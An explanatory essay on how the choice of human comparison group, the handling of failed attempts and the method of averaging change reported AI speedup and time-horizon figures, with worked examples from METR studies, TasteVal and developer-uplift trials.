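# How the Choice of Human Baseline Inflates or Deflates Claims of AI Speedup

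## What a claim of AI speedup compares

Speedup is the time people take to do a piece of work, divided by the time the same work takes with AI's help or when AI does it alone. If an engineer needs four hours to fix a bug and an AI system needs one, the speedup is 4. AI companies, evaluators and forecasters use these figures to describe how capable AI systems are and how much they change the pace of work. Most measurements so far are of software engineering and AI research.

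Machine logs supply much of the denominator of that fraction. To get the numerator, someone has to choose people, give them the task, time them and decide when they have finished. The result is a human baseline, the human performance (usually a completion time) that evaluators compare an AI result with. Baseliners are the people recruited to attempt the tasks, and the reference population is the wider group they stand in for, such as new contractors or a project's own maintainers. If nobody attempted the task, a person or a model estimates how long it would have taken, and the baseline is an assumed time.

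Three claims depend on human baselines. The first is that an AI working alone does a task faster than a person would. The second is that an AI can do tasks that take a person a certain number of hours. The third is that a person works faster with AI than without it. These claims are easily confused in newspapers and company announcements because all three are expressed as a number attached to human time.

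Even the simplest claim, about an AI working alone, covers only the tasks that the AI completes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". It gives no exact ratio because running time varies with the company hosting the model and the software around it.

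### Time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, from one-second multiple-choice questions to software projects of up to 30 hours, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

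p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. The AI's time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer; the fitting procedure finds both. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero, so the AI has a 50% chance of success on a task whose human time t equals h.

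With natural logarithms and β set to 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). An AI with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In this example, the horizon at 80% success is four times shorter than the horizon at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter for real models.

The formula includes the humans' time, t, but not the AI's own running time, so an agent that needs ten minutes for a two-hour task gets the same credit as one that needs ten hours. If every baseliner had taken twice as long, every t would double, the curve would fit exactly as well with h doubled, and the same AI with the same record of successes would have twice the horizon. The effect of using slower humans could be large, since Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make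 the same repairs.

A time horizon of eight hours does not mean that the AI speeds up work eightfold or that it works for eight hours. METR explains in its clarifications on the measure that converting a horizon into a speedup would require knowing how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also does not always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

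Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest revision in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set. It is harder to find people to do longer tasks under timed conditions.

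### Uplift

Uplift is the gain in a person's speed or output from using AI, compared with not using it or with using an older model. A person does the work in both conditions, and the human baseline is their work without AI or with the older model.

The other condition can also be work with a different AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the runs with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, an uplift of 1.8. This is the gain from replacing one AI with a better one, and the gain over a person with no AI could be much larger.

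Uplift also depends on which tasks are counted, because people change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The original day's work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in the value of the work is somewhere between these two figures, provided the engineer chooses tasks sensibly and judges the AI's help correctly.

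Speedup figures for the same company in the same quarter can differ widely depending on whether they measure code, researcher productivity or overall research progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate the effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives each researcher an uplift of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI does not multiply in the same way. Raising 2.8 to the power 0.55, one published guess at the weight of labour, gives an overall research speedup of about 1.8. Kwa's central estimate for researcher uplift is nearer 2.5, because AI may write wordier code or code that hardly matters,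 and some colleagues at METR reject the modelling.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent works for 30 minutes on a bug in a firm's billing software and produces a fix that nearly works. An employee then spends another 30 minutes correcting it. How much faster was this than doing the job without AI?

An insider who maintains the billing system would have needed 1 hour, and an equally competent outsider new to the code would have needed 6. A manager who asked for an estimate instead of timing anyone would have been told 20 hours.

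| Human comparison | Human time | Speedup, counting the AI run and the repair (1 hour) | Speedup, counting the AI run only (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1 hour | 1 | 2 |
| Outsider | 6 hours | 6 | 12 |
| Guess | 20 hours | 20 | 40 |

All the arithmetic in the table is correct. From the same event, the firm can report either that AI saved it nothing or that AI is forty times faster than people.

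Including failures would add more rows. Suppose the agent makes no progress on half of these faults, and the outsider then has to start from scratch. A fault now takes 1 hour when the agent nearly succeeds and 6.5 hours when it fails, or 3.75 hours on average. The outsider alone takes 6 hours, so the speedup drops from 6 to 1.6.

Real measurements have the same parts. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each session's successful output. The time with AI was the total of all ten-minute windows in which the staff member typed at least one message, so windows in which the agent worked without a new message didn't count. Dividing the estimated human time by the time with AI gave a speedup of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the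 person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because the model's estimates were usually longer than the staff's for the sessions that both estimated.

### The choices inside the number

Six choices lie behind any such figure. Each can push it either way.

| Choice | Pushes the figure up | Pushes the figure down |
|---|---|---|
| Who the human is | A less skilled person, or an outsider who must first learn the project | A top engineer, or an insider who knows the code |
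| How the evaluator gets the time | A guess that runs long | A guess that runs short |
| Which attempts count | Treating a failed human attempt as proof that the task takes longer; ignoring the AI's failures | Dropping failed human attempts; charging the AI for its failures |
| What the task is, and when it counts as finished | A tidy, self-contained task with an automatic test | Messy work that has to satisfy a reviewer |
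| What counts as AI time | The AI's running time only | Prompting, waiting, checking and repair as well |
| What the alternative is | Doing by hand work that nobody would have done by hand | Doing the work with an older AI model |

In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who worked on the original study, dismisses timing a random person off the street, since such people do not do these tasks in the real world. That still leaves a wide range of people who do. METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average but little or no context, meaning knowledge of the particular project beyond what the task description provides. METR accepts that its human times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need on a familiar project.

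Two of METR's choices push the same human times in the opposite direction, making them shorter. METR excludes unsuccessful attempts because, it says, baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. It acknowledges that the measured task lengths would rise if it treated each of these as a censored attempt, which shows only that the task takes that person longer than the time spent. METR also uses the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. A reader who knows of only one of these choices is about as likely to correct the published figure in the wrong direction as in the right one.

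Guesses are no more reliable in their direction. The model that judged the Claude Code sessions tended to guess long. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming issues, the estimates ran short: Kwa and colleagues found that they understated how long contractors needed for the easiest issues. (The annotators had in mind an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code, so part of the gap may be a difference in who the human is.)

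Arguments about AI speedup focus mostly on inflated claims, and the last choice in the table shows why. Epoch AI, a research group, used model judges to estimate the engineering effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It called the implied saving an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. But studies can also underestimate the speedup. When METR tried to repeat its experiment on developers with and without AI, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR (2026) concluded that their absence probably biased the measured speedup downwards. METR's earlier experiment had developers handle one issue at a time, so it could not measure any gain from running several agents at once.

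### Where the figures go

Forecasters build on these numbers directly. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend in time horizons, and their central estimate for when AI could finish software tasks that take a person a month was mid-2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as a year before. She inferred that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour roughly tenfold and noted that staff informally reported about twelvefold. Her forecast, which she got by naive extrapolation, was superintelligence within a year. The twelvefold figure is self-reported, so its baseline is each respondent's own idea of a working day without AI.

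Company safety rules also use such figures. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which the company distinguishes from a doubling of researchers' productivity. In November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or a remote contractor could do in eight hours than to a day's work by someone who knows the job. METR warns against reading it as one employee's working day. The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can score. A manager who cut a team of experienced maintainers because of that number would be relying on a comparison with people who had never seen the project.

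## Who the human is: skill and familiarity with the work

The human time for a task is longer when the person lacks either general skill or context. A junior programmer is slow because she is still learning to program. Even a senior programmer is slow on his first morning at a new company, because he doesn't know the company's code.

Some tasks need only skill. Rein told AXRP that an experienced data scientist might write a short script to process a small data file in a few minutes, while someone more junior might need 15 to 30. Both would find everything they need in the file and the instructions. Fixing a bug in a large program also requires familiarity with the software and the organization. Kwa and colleagues describe a maintainer who guesses the cause from past bugs in the same software, finds the right lines quickly and knows whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough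 repair. An excellent programmer from outside can't do any of these things on the first day.

METR's baseliners lack context, which probably lengthens the human times it measures. But Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners are also more skilled than the average software engineer, which may shorten those times. METR limits the effect of missing context by designing tasks that need little of it. It also ran one small experiment on work that had not been simplified in this way.

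### Maintainers against contractors

METR took five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of its own code repositories, all of them real work for its staff. It split one issue that contained two unrelated jobs, making six tasks. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same work. Maintainers then graded each solution as they would a colleague's: 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

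| Item | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Grade of contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: a script stops because a file is missing | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8: a statistical routine leaves out a weighting step | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | no time | – | – |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no time | – | – |
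| Issue 11: short comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The smallest ratio is an underestimate because the contractor spent 113 minutes on issue 8 without producing work the maintainers would accept, and finishing the repair would have taken longer.

Suppose an AI agent fixes issue 1 in 10 minutes. Against the contractor its speedup is 8.1. Against the maintainer it is 0.5, which means the agent took twice as long as the person who would normally have done the job. Someone also has to review the agent's work. The maintainers in the experiment needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, and adding that brings the two speedups down to 6 and 0.37. (Contractors who graded solutions took 8 minutes and agreed with one another much less than the maintainers did.)

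Dividing every published time horizon by 5 or 18 to get the horizon for insiders would be a mistake. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. That extra time was about the same whether the maintainer's job took 5 minutes or 20, which suggests that an outsider needs a fixed hour or so to find their way around. If the same held for an eight-hour repair, an outsider would need about nine hours and twenty minutes, only 1.17 times as long.

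A second small check by Kwa and colleagues fits this reading. Contractors attempted six issues from SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume some familiarity with the code. The four rated at under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as the annotators expected. Familiarity with the code could still matter more on long projects, where an outsider's early mistakes have time to accumulate. The one item in METR's repository that took a maintainer nearly four hours has no contractor time for comparison.

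### Which of the two does an AI resemble?

METR also ran three AI models from 2024 on the six items. The formula from the previous section predicts how often each model should succeed. The table below applies it to the four items that have both human times, with β set to 1, which is close to the slope for real models.

| Model | Time horizon | Predicted success, maintainer times | Predicted success, contractor times | Average grade |
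|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The last column includes partial credit, so it isn't strictly a success rate, but the contractor times still come much closer for all three models. Issue 11 shows why the maintainer times fail. It was among the maintainers' quickest jobs, taking them less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in 30 runs. This supports METR's advice to read a time horizon in terms of a newcomer's work rather than an insider's.

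The contractors and the models struggled with different things, though. Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques, such as DVC (a program for managing data files) or bootstrapping. The models knew these but struggled to work within a large existing codebase. A month on the job would presumably close most of the gap for a contractor, but it would not help a model that starts every task afresh.

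These are four contractor times from one repository, and one of them is for a slightly different task. The experiment also cannot separate skill from context. A contractor who has to look up bootstrapping, a standard statistical method, lacks general knowledge that the maintainers have. To isolate the effect of context, METR could time the same contractors again after several weeks on the project, or time the maintainers fixing bugs in someone else's code.

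*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* draws a harsher conclusion from the experiment than METR did. It argues that most software work needs a lot of context, so anyone who wants to know when AI will take over programming jobs should compare AI with people who know the project. On this view, METR should have given the baseliners more context instead of removing the need for it from the tasks.

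This is right for predicting the loss of existing jobs. But METR's arrangement has the advantage of giving the person and the AI the same starting information, so a difference in results can't come from one of them having seen the code before. Kwa and colleagues also address the longer run. A new employee typically learns the job and begins to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could handle month-long tasks could pick up context the way an employee does, and insiders' familiarity with the work would no longer protect them.

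### The people METR pays

METR's first time-horizon study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Outside contractors attempted the longer tasks. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for success and speed.

METR's own employees set the human times for the shortest tasks, those under a minute. For most of the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, which come from the RE-Bench set, METR fixed the human time at eight hours and measured how high a score people could reach. Kwa and colleagues warn that these scores may be too high because the baseliners were allowed to use AI tools. The curve runs from one second to many hours, and its human times come from METR staff at the short end and from contractors, some of whom had AI help, on longer tasks.

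One of the study's main authors writes on METR's website that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, but he doesn't say by how much. If they were twice as fast on every task, a twelve-hour horizon would shrink to six hours when measured by their times. A claim about how much of an AI company's own research its models can do should use the top engineers' times.

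Qualified people differ a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also suggests, but could not test, that METR's stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. This probably happened to some extent, since METR tried to give each baseliner suitable tasks.

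Timing only qualified people also leaves out the time they spent learning the skill, as Daniel Filan pointed out when he interviewed Rein on AXRP. Someone who can solve a simple differential equation may need a couple of minutes, about as long as it takes to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. The two tasks therefore get about the same human time, even though far fewer people can solve the equation and learning how takes years. Rein replied that METR does this on purpose. Many benchmarks already rank AIs by how few people can answer the questions, and he wanted to measure roughly how many steps in a row an AI can manage. Human time understates how much the AI helps a company that would otherwise have to search for a rare specialist.

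### Novices and experts with an AI assistant

Skill matters just as much when AI assists a person as when it works alone. Most trials have found that beginners gain more than experts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found this in an early, much-cited study of an AI assistant for customer support agents. For programming, the first widely quoted figure came from Peng and colleagues, who tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that they measured a gain of 55.8%. Every participant did the same small job, writing a web server in JavaScript, so familiarity with an existing codebase could not affect the result.

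Cui and colleagues then ran trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain was concentrated among juniors and that senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable speedup. If half the developers had gained nothing, the other half would have needed a gain of 52% to produce the 26% average, which would then describe neither group.

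The difference follows partly from how speedup is defined. Suppose a job takes a novice six hours and an expert two, but takes each of them one and a half hours with the same AI tool. The novice's speedup is 4 and the expert's is 1.33, entirely because the novice is slower without AI.

An average gain measured mostly on novices doesn't predict the gain for a team of experts. If AI raises the output of juniors by 40% and of seniors by 5%, a trial with 80 juniors and 20 seniors will report a gain of 33%, but a firm with 20 juniors and 80 seniors will gain only 12% from the same tool. A trial with seniors alone would report 5% and miss the large benefit for juniors. Readers can correct for the mix only if a study gives separate results for each group.

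*Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easily developers can later modify code written with AI help, describes two experiments that show how the choice of participants can affect the measured speedup. In one, people with an AI assistant finished 42.3% faster, and those who knew the least Python (the programming language) benefited most. Only nine of the participants were professional developers, and their average age was under 27. The other experiment found an average speedup of 21%, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' proficiency and familiarity with the task. In that experiment, more senior participants were faster with AI, an exception to the usual pattern in which less skilled people benefit most.

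Familiarity with a project may even turn an AI speedup into a slowdown. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that expertise, the novelty of the task and the maturity of the codebase can each change both the size and the direction of the effect.

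Most of these trials tested tools far weaker than today's agents, so their percentages are out of date. But experience still affects how people see AI in late 2026. For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 48 programmers rated 26 aspects of their work with and without AI. On 23 of the 26, those with at least five years of programming without AI rated AI-assisted work lower, relative to unassisted work, than the others did, partly because they rated unassisted work more highly. These are opinions, and a programmer can dislike a tool that makes her faster. But they suggest that veterans and newcomers compare AI with different memories of working without it, which is a problem for any survey that asks people how much faster they have become.

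### The best of several specialists

An evaluator can also set a very high human baseline. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. Its human baseline came from 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, each with research experience directly related to the assigned task. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it, having seen only a general description of the problem.

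The specialists and the AI models worked under the same rules. Both described experiments to a separate AI agent rather than writing code themselves. The agent ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100, a chip used for training AI, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The specialists were not allowed AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two specialists attempted each of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and its score is the average of all six.

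The main result is a multiplier: the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach some score, divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If the baseline needs 20 hours on the chip and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because the baseline was very demanding, the case that Opus 5.5 outperforms experts on these tasks is stronger than it would look from the multiplier alone.

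The 24 attempts average three per task. If three people are chosen at random from a group of equally qualified specialists, the fastest will on average be faster than 75% of the group, compared with 67% for the fastest of two. How much faster that person is than a typical specialist depends on how much specialists differ. If they differ about as much as METR's baseliners, for whom one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, the fastest of three is about twice as fast as a typical specialist.

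The skill of the human baseline can decide whether a model scores above or below human level. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, which makes it a little less efficient than the best human experts. Without the word "best", that claim would probably be wrong, because the same model would score about 1.7 against a typical specialist, under the assumption just made.

RE-Bench covers similar work, but Kwa and colleagues used a lower threshold for success. They counted an AI as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours. An AI that scored between the average expert and the best one would meet that threshold but still score below 1 on TasteVal.

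In other respects TasteVal's specialists were weaker than they might have been. They had to get used to directing an AI agent through written descriptions, and an automatic monitor sent back about six of their proposals per attempt, mostly because they had left out necessary details. Rejections per proposal fell by 69% between the first and the last ten hours of chip time, so the specialists were still learning the arrangement during the task. Rejected proposals used no chip time, however, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not take the rejections as clear evidence that the baseline was too weak. The specialists also had exceptional skill but only modest context. A few hours of reading can't replace months on a problem, and a researcher who had spent a year on one of the tasks might have done even better.

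In this baseline, the average human attempt cost $9,123, and the median specialist worked for 67 hours. At that price, few evaluators will collect enough attempts to show how a typical expert would perform, and the best of two or three attempts depends heavily on who happened to sign up.

### One person or a team

All these baselines time one person working alone. That is natural for a task of a few hours, but companies rarely assign a project of several months to one person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a METR colleague's proposal to rate long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

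Cotra's argument starts from how easily people can divide work. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work is a little easier to split, although the parts keep affecting each other. A month of work often goes better if somebody writes a plan and hands out the pieces. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are really many tasks of a few weeks each, just as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks. METR already treats an extreme case this way, counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

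Using a team instead of one programmer as the baseline can change the speedup enormously. Suppose a project would take one programmer 1,000 hours, of which 40 hours must happen in sequence and the rest can be shared out. A team of twelve would finish in 40 + 960/12 = 120 hours if coordination takes no time. An AI system that delivers the project in 20 hours is 50 times as fast as the lone programmer and 6 times as fast as the team. If the AI system runs many agents in parallel, the team is the fairer baseline for speed. It is the wrong baseline for labour saved, because the twelve people still work 1,000 hours in total.

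Team time would also help explain an oddity that Cotra noticed in March 2026. The best model then had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, yet AI agents had already produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would take one person weeks or months. Finishing such projects is less surprising if they split cleanly into shorter pieces.

Cotra doubts that work can always be split among a team. People on a long project benefit from a shared understanding of the whole that no list of assignments captures, and she guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months. Some work, such as a mathematician's year on a hard conjecture, can hardly be divided at all. With a team baseline, evaluators must also choose the team's size, and they could raise or lower the speedup by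 changing it. Few would pay a dozen engineers to spend weeks on a test, so team times would mostly be assumed rather than measured.

### Choosing people to fit the question

A company that would otherwise hire a freelancer for a one-off job should compare the AI with a freelancer. For issue 1 in METR's repository, the right human time is then the contractor's full 81 minutes, including the time spent getting to know the repository, because the company would have paid for that too.

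If the maintainer is available to fix the bug herself, the human time is 5 minutes. To find out whether AI helps her, an evaluator has to measure her work on her own project with and without it. The evaluator can't infer this from the contractor's time or from a trial full of juniors. A firm that wants to know whether AI could take over her job also needs insiders as the baseline, and it should test the AI with the notes, documents and past discussions it would have in real use.

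Claims that an AI matches or beats the best people need a baseline like TasteVal's, with prepared specialists and several attempts at each task. The evaluator should state how many people tried and give the typical result beside the best one. To show what the AI can achieve at its best, the evaluator should compare its best run with the best human attempt, allowing the same number of tries for each.

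## Timing people: which attempts count and how they are averaged

A task in METR's collection typically has about four timed human attempts, as Fithian notes, and some of them fail. The evaluator has to turn these attempts into one human time, which can differ several-fold depending on which attempts count and how they are averaged.

### METR's procedure

Most of METR's measured times for tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The person being timed, called a baseliner, gets the same instructions as an AI agent and works in the same computing environment. A program scores the result, and the attempt succeeds if the score reaches a target. METR records the baseliner's screen and voice so that staff can check for cheating.

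Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. That 62% is not quite a success rate, because the dropped attempts include some on tasks outside their selection and some that broke the rules, for instance by using forbidden AI tools. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of how long its successful attempts took. If nobody succeeded under test conditions, METR estimated the time.

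The recorded time for these tasks includes reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at 10 minutes may therefore contain only 2.5 minutes of work. Those few minutes of overhead make little difference in an eight-hour task. METR built a separate web application for tasks under a minute because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. In that application, timing starts after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer.

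Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does. Human times are roughly log-normal, so people who take twice the typical time are about as common as people who take half of it, and the geometric mean is a good measure of that typical time. But a firm that wants to know how much labour AI saves should use the ordinary average, because it pays for every hour. If one employee does a job in 1 hour and another does it in 4, the firm has paid for an average of 2.5 hours per job, while the geometric mean is 2 hours.

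### Dropping the failures

Only baseliners' successful attempts count towards a task's human time, even though an AI's failures lower its time horizon. People who would have needed longest are the most likely to run out of time or give up, so the successful attempts come disproportionately from fast people. The human time is then too short, and an AI that completes the task gets too little credit.

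*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. The time people need is spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours for one task and between 1 and 100 hours for the other. METR mostly stopped baseliners at eight hours. The people who finish either task by then are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both tasks get a human time of just under 4 hours, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The only sign of the difference is the share who finish, 78% for the first task and 7% for the second, which METR's human times don't reflect.

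Dropping failed attempts introduces little bias for short tasks. On those under a minute, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the times for these tasks and think they may be too short.

They defend the rule on two grounds. First, measuring how the chance of success rises with time spent would be expensive because it would take many attempts at each task. In a reply to the *Notes*, one of them wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people. Second, they argue that many of the failures were irrelevant to AI, since some people lacked the expertise for the task and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. METR's pay scheme also encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up early, since they could then move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

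This is a good reason not to read the failure rate as a measure of human ability, but a weaker reason to ignore failures when estimating how long a task takes. When someone quits because finishing would take all day, that is evidence the task is long, though quitting out of boredom after 20 minutes is little evidence of anything about the task. Kwa and colleagues accept that some human failures have causes that also affect AI, such as when a task requires guessing.

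Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models. They expected about 8 hours, because they paid people for up to 8 hours per task, but got about 1.5 hours, meaning that people failed about half the time on tasks that took successful people that long. The AI model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same study, which, taken literally, means it had already overtaken the people whose times defined the scale.

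Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low, again because of the pay scheme. The figure is also unstable because people's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis that fitted human success with the curve exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. The fitted κ was about 0.37, whereas a constant chance of failing in each hour would give a κ of 1.

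Suppose METR's baseliners follow this curve and one in five of their failures on 1.5-hour tasks came from boredom or interruptions. If those attempts had succeeded instead, the success rate at 1.5 hours would be 60%. The 50% horizon would then move from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, so a modest disagreement about why people failed can more than double the human horizon. With κ equal to 1, it would move only to 2 hours.

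### One task, four attempts

The rule for counting and averaging attempts can change the measured speedup considerably. Suppose two people finish a task in 1 hour and 4 hours, two others give up after 8 hours each, and an AI completes it in 30 minutes.

The geometric mean of the successes is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours, and the ordinary average is 2.5. To include the people who gave up, the evaluator can treat them as censored attempts and use a survival estimate, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial before it ends. The simplest version assumes that everyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have worked already. If this rate is λ, the probability of the four results is proportional to

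λe^(−λ) × λe^(−4λ) × e^(−8λ) × e^(−8λ) = λ²e^(−21λ)

This is largest when λ = 2/21. The average time to finish is 1/λ, or 10.5 hours, which is the total time worked divided by the number of successes.

| How the evaluator treats the attempts | Human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only, geometric mean | 2 hours | 4 |
| Successes only, ordinary average | 2.5 hours | 5 |
| Constant rate, geometric mean | 5.9 hours | 12 |
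| Log-normal times, geometric mean | 7.1 hours | 14 |
| Constant rate, ordinary average | 10.5 hours | 21 |

The constant-rate model is very crude. It leaves out differences in skill and assumes that someone who has been stuck for seven hours is as likely to finish in the next hour as someone who has just started. Even if the model were right, two successes would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 3 to 87 hours, which corresponds to a speedup of 6 to 170.

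To go from a speedup of 4 to one of 21, the evaluator also makes two changes at once, adding the failures and switching from a geometric mean to an ordinary average. If the evaluator adds the failures but keeps the geometric mean, the speedup is 12 (third row of the table), or 14 if times are assumed to be log-normal, as Kwa and colleagues found (fourth row). Counting the failures therefore roughly triples the speedup in this example, and the choice of average accounts for the rest.

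The example is more extreme than METR's data, in which counting failed attempts raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. One possible reason is that people who fail tend to give up early. If the two unsuccessful people had quit after half an hour, the constant-rate estimate would be 6 hours divided by 2 successes, or 3 hours, and the speedup would be 6.

Early exits are common elsewhere too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 2,893 attempts by members of the public at interactive puzzles. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1. Averaging all the durations would make the puzzles look quicker to solve than they are, because it would count quitting times as solving times. In the example with early quitters, the same mistake would give an average of 1.5 hours, less than the 2.5 hours for the successes alone.

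### Witkin's criticism of the baseliners

Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI publication Transformer, argues that METR's human times are too long and come from too few people. He reports that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, and that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. He calculates that each task in the time-horizon study had about three successful attempts. He considers it unscientific to generalize from these people to all software engineers, let alone to all humans.

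He is right that such a group can't represent all engineers. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals, so a reader can still take the times as those of competent contractors. But the small number of attempts is a serious problem for any single task. If one standard deviation between people is a factor of 2.3, as in METR's data, the geometric mean of three attempts will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6, and so will any speedup quoted for that task.

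Witkin's other main objection is to how baseliners were paid. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so those who took longer earned more. Those who succeeded also received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of twice that amount. Witkin concludes that most people had a financial incentive to work slowly, since they could not expect to be the fastest.

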